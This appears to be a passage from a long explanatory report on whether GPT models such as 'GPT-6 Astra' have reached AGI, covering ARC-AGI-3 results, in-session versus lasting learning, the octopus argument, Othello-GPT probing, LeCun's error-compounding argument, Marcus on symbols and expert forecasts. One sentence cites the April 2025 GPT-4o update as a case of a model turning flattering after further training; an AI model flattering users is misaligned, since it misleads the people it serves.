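Astra's results elsewhere suggest that its progress on ARC-AGI-3 overstates its general progress. OpenAI lists Astra at 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a range of other benchmarks. We might expect a larger difference if Astra's general ability to learn had improved as much as its ARC-AGI-3 results suggest. However, many of the index's benchmarks test knowledge and skills the models already had, so better learning might not raise their scores.

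Chollet responds to the objection by continuing to make new tests. In 2024 he proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This criterion answers the charge that no result could ever satisfy him, and it means that passing any one test does little to show that AGI has arrived. But whether the criterion is met depends on how hard people look for such tasks and which ones they consider fair.

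ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said when it launched the test that a top score wouldn't prove that a model was. The test's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. For its next tests, ARC Prize is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. These abilities are important but not easy for ordinary people. If the foundation can no longer find simple tasks that the models fail, Chollet's own criterion for AGI will be nearly met.

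### Learning that lasts

Astra succeeded in these games by learning within a session, since only its context changed. If it started the same game again without that context, it would have to work out the rules from the beginning, whereas a person who learns a game still knows it days later.

A developer could keep training a model while people use it, but there are practical reasons not to:

- Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as just processing it.
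- Many users share one set of parameters, so something the model learned from one person could affect its answers to everyone or reveal private information. Giving each user a separate version would be expensive.
- New training can damage old skills, as it did when InstructGPT got worse at translation.
- Safety tests apply to the version that the developer tested. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed how quickly further training can change a model's behaviour.

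Some ARC contestants do change their models' parameters during the test. The team that won the 2025 contest, with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, fine-tuned its model on the examples in each new puzzle. A much smaller system called CompressARC starts every puzzle with a random network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solves 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but carries nothing over from one puzzle to the next. For learning to last, the changes to the parameters also have to accumulate without erasing what the model knew before.

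OpenAI's products use written records instead. ChatGPT's memory feature can save a detail, such as a user's nut allergy, and add it to the context of later conversations. Astra's notes in Codex serve the same purpose. Longer context windows help too. In one test, models had to find the right one of several similar items in a conversation of about 500,000 to a million tokens. Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%.

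Such records work well for facts and decisions. An agent that handles a company's invoices for six months can save the rule that payments above $5,000 need two signatures, and a list of suppliers who have changed their bank details. An experienced bookkeeper also learns to notice when an invoice looks wrong, often without being able to explain why. An agent can't write down a pattern it hasn't recognised, and it may not search for an old note if nothing in the new invoice points to it.

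Reading notes also takes work each time. Sunehag compares a chess novice, who has to calculate a lot, with an expert who understands the same position almost at once. A good book would help the novice, but they would still have to find the right page and work out how it applies. Training can build the expert's kind of skill into a model's parameters, which now usually happens when the developer trains a new version.

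In the standard harness, Astra could write down whatever it liked, but it still did far worse than when the harness kept its private reasoning. This suggests that written notes miss a lot. If they lose that much within a single game, they will probably lose more over months of work. Better note-taking could narrow the gap, and it may partly explain GPT-6.2 Astra's higher score with the standard harness.

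The line between a record and a skill is sometimes blurry, though. When Astra writes a program that finds routes through a maze, it can save and reuse the program. The model's parameters haven't changed, but the model and its files together can do something they couldn't do before. Sunehag argues that whether a system knows something can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. An agent that built a large library of such programs would have a form of lasting learning, at least for tasks that a program can do.

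ARC-AGI-3 can't show how much learning lasts from one game to the next, because it treats every game as a fresh start. A test of lasting learning would have an agent play many related games over several weeks and measure whether it needed fewer actions in the fiftieth than in the first. Testers could then remove the agent's notes to see how much of the improvement depended on them.

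## Whether predicting text can produce understanding

A model with a perfect memory might still not understand what it remembers. Some critics think training on text can't produce understanding at all, and they give three main reasons.

| Objection | Best-known critics | Failure it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains words but not the things they refer to, so a model can't learn meaning from it | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller | Useless answers about new situations in the real world |
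| A model that writes one token at a time accumulates errors and lacks a model of the world | Yann LeCun | Long answers that are almost always wrong |
| Neural networks need an explicit ability to manipulate symbols | Gary Marcus | Mistakes on cases unlike the training data |

Bender and Koller's objection also has a part that good performance can't refute, because it depends on what counts as understanding.

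### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, its form. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it, and understanding as working out i from e.

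Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. A language model in training sees many expressions but no intents, so in their view it lacks the information it would need to learn meaning.

They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

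The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that about similar messages. It has never seen a coconut or a rope and couldn't build the catapult. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has no useful answer. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar problem, one of its answers was to strap the sticks to your chest and run away.

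In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues built on this argument. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together sequences of words according to how often they combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that the resulting text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and that it seems meaningful because readers automatically look for an intention behind words.

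One prediction in *Climbing towards NLU* soon proved wrong. The paper reports five GPT-2 completions of "Three plus five equals", none of which gave the answer eight. Bender and Koller argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. GPT-3, released the same year as the paper and trained only on next-token prediction, solved every two-digit addition problem in its test when its prompt included examples.

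The bear example is also not quite a fair test of GPT models, because the octopus has heard only two people chatting, while GPT models learn from text by millions of people, some of whom know about bears. Bender and Koller anticipated this objection and argued that more text wouldn't help, because people constantly say new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that memorising replies is the only way to predict text well. A model that had learned how the things described in the text relate to each other could answer messages it had never seen.

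### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello to test whether next-token prediction can produce such a model. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To know which moves are legal, you therefore need to know how earlier moves changed the board.

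Researchers trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "F4". The model was not given the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. They also trained a version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games with any opening was 0.02%, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

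To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they used a probe, a small separate network that tries to read a fact from another network's internal vectors:

1. They ran Othello-GPT on part of a game and recorded the vector for the latest move in one layer.
2. They trained the probe to tell from this vector whether each square was empty, black or white.
3. They tested the probe on vectors it hadn't trained on.

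The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. Similar probes on a network with random parameters were wrong about 26%.

A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the vectors:

1. They chose one square, such as E6, and decided to turn its disc from white to black.
2. They adjusted the vector until the probe read E6 as black, and repeated this in each later layer.
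3. They let Othello-GPT finish its prediction and compared its moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

In 1,000 such cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the vectors unchanged. In another 1,000 cases, which used positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have produced those answers by remembering games, because no legal game contains such positions.

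*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a comparison. Suppose something outside your window keeps calling out legal moves in your board game, and you find two kinds of seeds there, laid out in a grid that matches the board. You would conclude that the caller was keeping track of the game. Changing the model's vectors is like moving a seed and hearing a different move.

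Later work strengthened the finding. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, had misclassified more than 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. They could flip a disc by just adding one fixed vector in each layer.

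Some of a probe's accuracy could come simply from information about who played where. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this by comparing probes with summaries of the moves that ignore flipping. It concluded that the case for a world model is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

Othello-GPT's representation of the board explains only part of its play. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. An empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, so the model may be using a shortcut based on which squares are empty. Changing its representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, which suggests that it uses both methods.

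### From a board to the world

Othello-GPT shows that a next-token predictor can build a model of the world that produced its training data, at least when that world is a game on a 64-square board. Evidence about larger models is less complete. Research reviewed by Keller and Eisenmann has found neurons that respond to particular concepts and circuits (groups of connected parts) that carry out several steps of reasoning. If a model were asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, such a circuit would first activate a representation of Texas and then use it to reach Austin. But researchers are still far from explaining everything a large model does.

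Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves determines the position exactly. Text leaves out much of what people learn by looking. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that the person would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared if the prompt stated that the person could see inside. The models could represent what someone believed, but they had not inferred from the bag's transparency that the person could see the popcorn.

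Othello-GPT also has no connection to real boards. It wouldn't recognise a photograph of one, and the researchers who trained the probe supplied the link between its vectors and the game. Bender and Koller had anticipated this kind of evidence and denied that a network's internal representations are meanings, because nothing connects them to the world. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that language models have no model of any world, but they don't show whether a model's words refer to anything.

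### Images, feedback and actions

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, which describes GPT-3 but not its successors. They accepted that a model could learn some meaning from other data, such as text paired with photographs. They even accepted that a model could in principle learn what code means from the tests programmers include in public code, which state what a program should output for a given input. But they thought developers would first have to equip the model to recognise those tests.

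OpenAI's models have since learned from much more than text. Pictures can link the word "coconut" to what coconuts look like, though not to how heavy they are. The rankings used to train InstructGPT contained information about what people wanted from an answer. An agent that clicks "Save" and sees a new file appear gets evidence of what the word refers to.

The objection therefore doesn't apply to GPT-6 Astra without a new argument. The Spanish AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras still repeated its conclusion in *Reacción a "OpenAI’s new Astra model"*, writing that Astra "operates exclusively on linguistic form". That is hard to reconcile with Astra's ability to read screenshots and operate software. If he replied that screenshots are just more patterns to a computer, he would have to explain why the signals from a person's eyes are any different.

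### Do errors accumulate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a mathematical objection. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

As with the Tower of Hanoi, small chances of error add up. Even with a 0.1% chance of error per token, a 10,000-token answer is almost never correct. Halving that chance only doubles the length a model can manage with the same success. LeCun wrote that the problem could not be fixed "without a major redesign". He was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

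The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) points out that the algebra is correct but asks whether trained systems behave this way, especially when something checks their work.

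To see how much recovery matters, suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that a model on the wrong track corrects itself with probability r. If p is its chance of being on the right track now, its chance after the next step is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)r

Over many steps this settles at r / (e + r), however long the task is. The table uses invented rates of e = 1% and r = 10%.

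| Steps | Chance of being right without recovery | Chance of being right with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% |

Recovering from an error helps when only the final result counts, as when a reasoning model drops a wrong guess and tries another. It doesn't help when every token must be right the first time, as in a list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi. Sinha and colleagues found that one error can also make later ones more likely.

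*Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* presents a more careful version of LeCun's argument, which compares a model's probabilities with those of the text it imitates. If the two differ at all, the model's texts become exponentially less typical of the original as they get longer. But an atypical text can still be correct, such as a sound proof written in an odd style.

The evidence is against a general law that models' success rates decline exponentially as tasks get longer. In METR's tests, GPT-5 did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. The long proofs of 2026 would also have been almost impossible if models couldn't recover from mistakes. Models are still less reliable on long tasks than on short ones, but redesigning them is not the only way to improve them.

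LeCun also claims that language models lack a world model, meaning the ability to predict how an action will change the world and to plan accordingly. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying that the models are useful but lack essential components of intelligence. He also said that people get much richer experience through their senses than the models get from text. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. For a video of a car on a tree-lined road, it might predict where the car will be but not the position of every leaf.

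Othello-GPT only partly answers this, because it keeps track of a board but never learned to plan. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence, because Astra had to discover what its actions did and plan several moves ahead. ARC Prize concluded that Astra could build models of cause and effect in unfamiliar games, though games with fixed rules are much simpler than the real world. Astra had trained on more than text, so its success doesn't show that text would have been enough. Researchers can separately test whether a GPT model could predict what will happen in a messy kitchen well enough to control a robot there.

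### Do networks need symbols?

Gary Marcus's objection is about how neural networks handle rules. In an interview with Leah Hoffmann for *Communications of the ACM*, he said that neural networks, as people usually use them, are function approximators. They fit a curve through their training examples, and the curve may be wrong for other inputs.

Suppose a simple neural network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it may still put a 0 at the end. A program with the rule "output x, whatever x is" copies odd numbers correctly because x is a symbol that can stand for any number. Marcus therefore favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

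In *GPT-5* (2025), a post about that model's release, Gary Marcus argued that the latest models still had a weakness he had identified in 1998, the failure to generalise beyond the training data. In December 2025 he told an audience that large language models lacked world models and were only a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*.

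A list of mistakes can't settle this objection if every new mistake counts as support and no correction counts against it. This difficulty arose in an earlier exchange about Marcus's published lists of errors by GPT models. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that later models had quickly fixed most of the errors. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem was solved.

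In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the day OpenAI launched the model, Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic world models. He was referring to the notes Astra wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P stands for the player wherever it is.

Marcus described his reaction as very tentative. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works.

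Astra's notes support his view that symbols are useful for reasoning about unfamiliar situations, but count against the stronger view that developers must build symbol manipulation into a system because training a network won't produce it. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Astra learned to write such notes in training. Keller and Eisenmann likewise report that symbol-like representations have emerged inside transformers, although nothing in the design explicitly encourages them.

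People had already argued over a version of this question in 2025, when Marcus claimed that models with access to programming tools supported his view. In a Hacker News discussion of his article *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter mocked the idea that he had been right all along because models do better with the programming language Python. Another replied that Marcus's point was that leaders in the field had dismissed the need for symbols.

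A model that writes a program and runs it is a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic system, since ordinary software carries out the rules. López de Mántaras calls Astra neurosymbolic for a similar reason, because some of its most spectacular results needed extra tools and memory. But Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that didn't let it run code, so it had to write the symbols and work out their consequences itself. Unless Astra contains a symbolic component that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, that result supports the view that a neural network can learn to use symbols.

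Built-in symbols may still make a system cheaper to run. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.5%, compared with the winning score of 24%. All three scores are far below GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8%, so the experiment is better evidence that hybrid systems are efficient than that they are necessary.

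At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about whether AI would manage ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The Physics Forums user gleem gives the full list in the discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*.

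Marcus wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. Astra's game results and the proofs that OpenAI's models have written in Lean come close to two of them, though "almost any" game and "arbitrary" proofs are demanding conditions. If models succeed, his doubts about what they can do will look wrong, but researchers would still have to look inside the models to find out whether they needed symbols to succeed.

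### Understanding apart from performance

Some translation systems train on separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired translations. Even if these systems became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, Bender and Koller would not have concluded that the systems understood language. They wrote that such a result might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A critic could say the same about any other task that a text-only model learned to do.

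They drew on the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following rules in books. To people outside the room, the answers seem to come from someone who understands Chinese. Searle held that nothing in the room understands it. His argument already assumes that the answers are perfect, so better answers wouldn't affect it.

Bender and Koller also claimed that a system trained only on text would eventually fail a sensitive enough test. People can accept either this prediction about performance or Searle's view without accepting the other. If the octopus had told A how to drive off the bear, she would have survived, though philosophers could still have argued about whether it understood her. Only the prediction matters for definitions of AGI based on what a system can do.

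## The argument that GPT models have reached AGI

Several researchers think that current models already meet a definition of AGI based on what a system can do. Debates about this often run together three different claims:

1. The GPT series is progress toward AGI.
2. The methods behind the series are enough to produce AGI.
3. GPT models have already reached AGI.

If GPT models have reached AGI, the other two claims are also true. But the series could be progress toward AGI even if AGI also requires an invention that nobody has made yet, and the methods could be enough to reach AGI even if no model has done so.

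### Who says that AGI is here

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and former Google research director Peter Norvig argued that models such as ChatGPT had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but unlike earlier machines it could run many kinds of program, so people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

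They accepted that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and weren't qualified to work as lawyers or doctors, even though they could pass the exams. They therefore used "AGI" to mean something close to general-purpose AI, with only a modest requirement for skill. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) replied that overconfident predictions about AGI were not new. In the 1960s, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought researchers could solve computer vision in a summer. This history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the 2023 claim was wrong.

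In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". Its authors were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They required strong performance within many fields as well as breadth, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. They sorted the evidence into three tiers:

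- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They didn't require the superhuman tier, because very few people reach it either.

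At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman said "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He said AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stronger statement from him, "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves. OpenAI did not formally declare that it had reached AGI.

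"I think we're there" is a direct claim, and much stronger than saying that a feeling is "not unreasonable", which commits Brockman to very little. Siegler notes that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", so it is hard to tell which standard he thought Astra had met.

Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", Forrester reports.

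The *Nature* comment does give an argument, which we can set out in three premises:

1. AGI requires abilities about as broad and strong as a person's, but not perfection.
2. Behaviour is enough evidence that a system has such abilities.
3. Current models behave like a system that has them.

If all three are true, current models are AGI.

### Does AGI require more than this?

Chen and colleagues point out that no human knows everything or can do every mental task. They don't think hallucinations rule out general intelligence in a model, because people also have false memories and biases.

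In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that this weakens the original meaning of AGI, which required robust, flexible ability in unfamiliar situations. They are only partly right about the history. The book that popularized the term did require learning to solve new problems, but Mark Gubrud's earlier definition was mainly about doing human work.

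*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, makes a different objection, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A ten-year-old child has general intelligence, but a machine with the same abilities would not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because it would not outperform people at most economically valuable work.

The comparison with imperfect humans also leaves out that people can fill their gaps by learning, whereas a GPT model's parameters don't change during use. In TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*, Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, says that a true AGI would learn continuously. He considers today's language models "vastly inferior to a one year old human child" in basic aspects of open-ended thinking.

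Chen and colleagues reply to a related objection, that models need far more examples than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is a good answer to complaints about slow learning in training, but it doesn't address models' failure to keep learning after they are deployed.

They also deny that general intelligence requires acting on one's own initiative. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, a reader called Will Conner objected that they had dismissed this requirement too quickly. He suggested that a generally intelligent system may have to form new goals when its situation changes. An oracle could meet a definition of AGI based on mental tasks,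 but not the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy.

Critics can also set the standard too high. Forrester accuses Marcus of judging the models by the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Almost no one could do those, so failing at them would not show that a model falls short of human ability.

### Is behaviour enough?

We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge AI the same way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agree, arguing that if a system passes a well-designed test, it shouldn't matter how the system works, and that if a pass doesn't convince us, we should improve the test.

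The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous with the old counterexample of a machine that only looks up answers in a table listing every possible typed message with a sensible answer. The machine could pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

No one could build such a table. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token messages, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this but says his point is about the concept of intelligence. He is right that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it could still be very good evidence of it, since every system we will ever meet has to produce its answers without such a table.

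His stronger argument is about background knowledge. We can usually recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but we should look more closely if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. In the same way, we know that developers trained language models on human writing. The rule for updating on evidence shows why this matters:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(pass | understands) / P(pass | doesn't understand)

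Suppose that anyone who understands the law has a 90% chance of passing a law exam. If a person without that understanding would pass only 1% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that they understand by 90. If a model could pass 45% of the time just by matching patterns from old exam papers, a pass only doubles the odds. (These numbers are invented.)

By the same rule, some results are good evidence because they are much harder to explain away than exam scores. Nobody had solved the unit distance problem before May 2026, so OpenAI's model can't have copied the solution. Astra also had to work out the rules of the secret ARC-AGI-3 games for itself.

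Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs of people, even ones they have never seen, but that doesn't mean they can reason flexibly. The paper also cites an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but they were confident in cases where people withheld judgement for lack of evidence. This is a real difference, but the researchers found it by studying more of the models' behaviour, so it is an argument for better tests and doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence.

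López de Mántaras warns that fluent language leads people to imagine a mind behind it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept that this happens and name the effect after Chauncey Gardiner, a film character whom people take seriously only because he looks the part. The effect is a good reason to distrust impressions from a chat, including those of the judges in a Turing test, but it does not influence a program that checks a proof.

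### Do the models have human breadth?

Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human mental abilities. He was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also thinks ARC-AGI-3 tests only one part of intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems and adapt efficiently.

Chen and colleagues would answer that general intelligence doesn't have to cover everything. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and we don't think less of human intelligence because people can't. They likewise don't count the lack of a body against general intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence.

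That answer is reasonable for a few odd failures, but less so for a weakness that affects most kinds of work. Forrester, which thinks AGI has arrived, still finds that today's models don't adapt to a person's preferences over months or build the shared understanding that a colleague would.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly criticize the use of benchmarks. They report that in medical tests, models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. This suggests that the models had learned features of the tests. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This estimate is weaker evidence because it is a forecast, and companies can be slow to adopt even very capable technology.

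Their treatment of mathematics is outdated. They describe AI solutions to Erdős's problems as mostly a fast search through existing techniques, and note that some were open only because few people had tried them. Neither point applies to the unit distance proof, which contradicted what most experts probably believed and used a partly new construction.

López de Mántaras adds that Astra's results are mixed. It trails Anthropic's Claude on some measures of software development and does worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on some other benchmarks. The comparison with Claude says little about whether Astra is AGI, since two AGI systems could have different strengths. The comparison with Sol is more relevant because it shows that a newer model can get worse in some areas while improving in others.

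The evidence for human-level breadth is therefore good for tasks that a model can finish in one session with clear instructions, but much weaker for work that depends on months of experience. Whether the argument in *Nature* succeeds depends largely on whether a system must be able to do that kind of work to count as AGI.

### The charge of marketing

López de Mántaras calls OpenAI's statements about AGI a marketing strategy to attract venture capital. OpenAI has a lot to gain. Information Age reports that investors value it at more than $852 billion and that it is preparing to go public. Huang's company is a major partner of OpenAI.

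A financial motive is a good reason to discount statements that outsiders can't check, such as Brockman's impression of Astra. It doesn't affect the ARC-AGI-3 scores, which the ARC Prize Foundation measured, or the argument by Chen and colleagues, which readers can judge by its premises.

Critics have interests too. Goertzel runs companies developing a different kind of AI, and Marcus has spent decades defending a rival theory, but these interests don't make their arguments wrong either. The charge of self-interest also fits Sam Altman poorly, because shortly before the launch he said that declaring AGI would have no significance.

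### Will current methods be enough?

Whether current methods will lead to AGI depends on what counts as a current method. A definition limited to pre-training larger models is out of date, because OpenAI itself no longer relies on that alone. But including anything OpenAI might add later would make the claim impossible to disprove. The writer Benjamin Todd uses a more helpful list: pre-training, reinforcement learning, more computation while the model answers, and better harnesses.

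The best-known survey on the question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up" current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, took this to mean that the industry was investing in a dead end. That goes beyond what the survey asked, since larger models could be profitable, or form part of an AGI, without being enough to produce one.

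The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55% answered the questions about reasoning, and 31% answered those about robots and other AI with a body, so the 76% is probably based on fewer than 475 people's answers.

The AAAI published the results in March 2025, before GPT-5. According to The Decoder, the panel of experienced researchers who wrote the report thought that AI systems were poor at long-term planning and could not learn continuously or remember particular events as people do. Models have since become much better at planning but still cannot learn continuously.

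Another result from the survey now looks doubtful. Nearly 62% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought human-level reasoning would require AI to be at least half symbolic, relying heavily on explicit rules and logic. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI's models produced the proofs of 2026 without such a design, though some used a symbolic program to check the results.

Opinion was more evenly divided in an earlier survey with a different question. In late 2023, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts and analysts whether scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had arrived. About 45% thought this likely and 49% unlikely. Respondents could expect AGI by 2040 and still think it would require new methods.

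### How good have the forecasts been?

Expert doubts should carry less weight if experts have often underestimated AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

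| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, at the current rate | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
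| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's. He thinks he went wrong partly by assuming that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. A straight line from 2% to 4% gives 6% next, but if each generation of models doubles the score, the next results are 8% and 16%.

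The forecast about mathematics is the most relevant to the AAAI result because it also came from AI researchers. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve such a problem was nearly 28 years too late. The researchers underestimated what current methods could do in mathematics.

Other forecasting records are less one-sided. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, although their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario written in 2025, describes AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that progress had run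 at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Several of the biggest forecasting errors were in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Researchers could be wrong about those subjects and still be right about continuous learning, which is harder to train for. The forecasting record therefore makes the 76% less persuasive as a prediction, but it doesn't show that current methods will be enough.

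### Progress or a detour?

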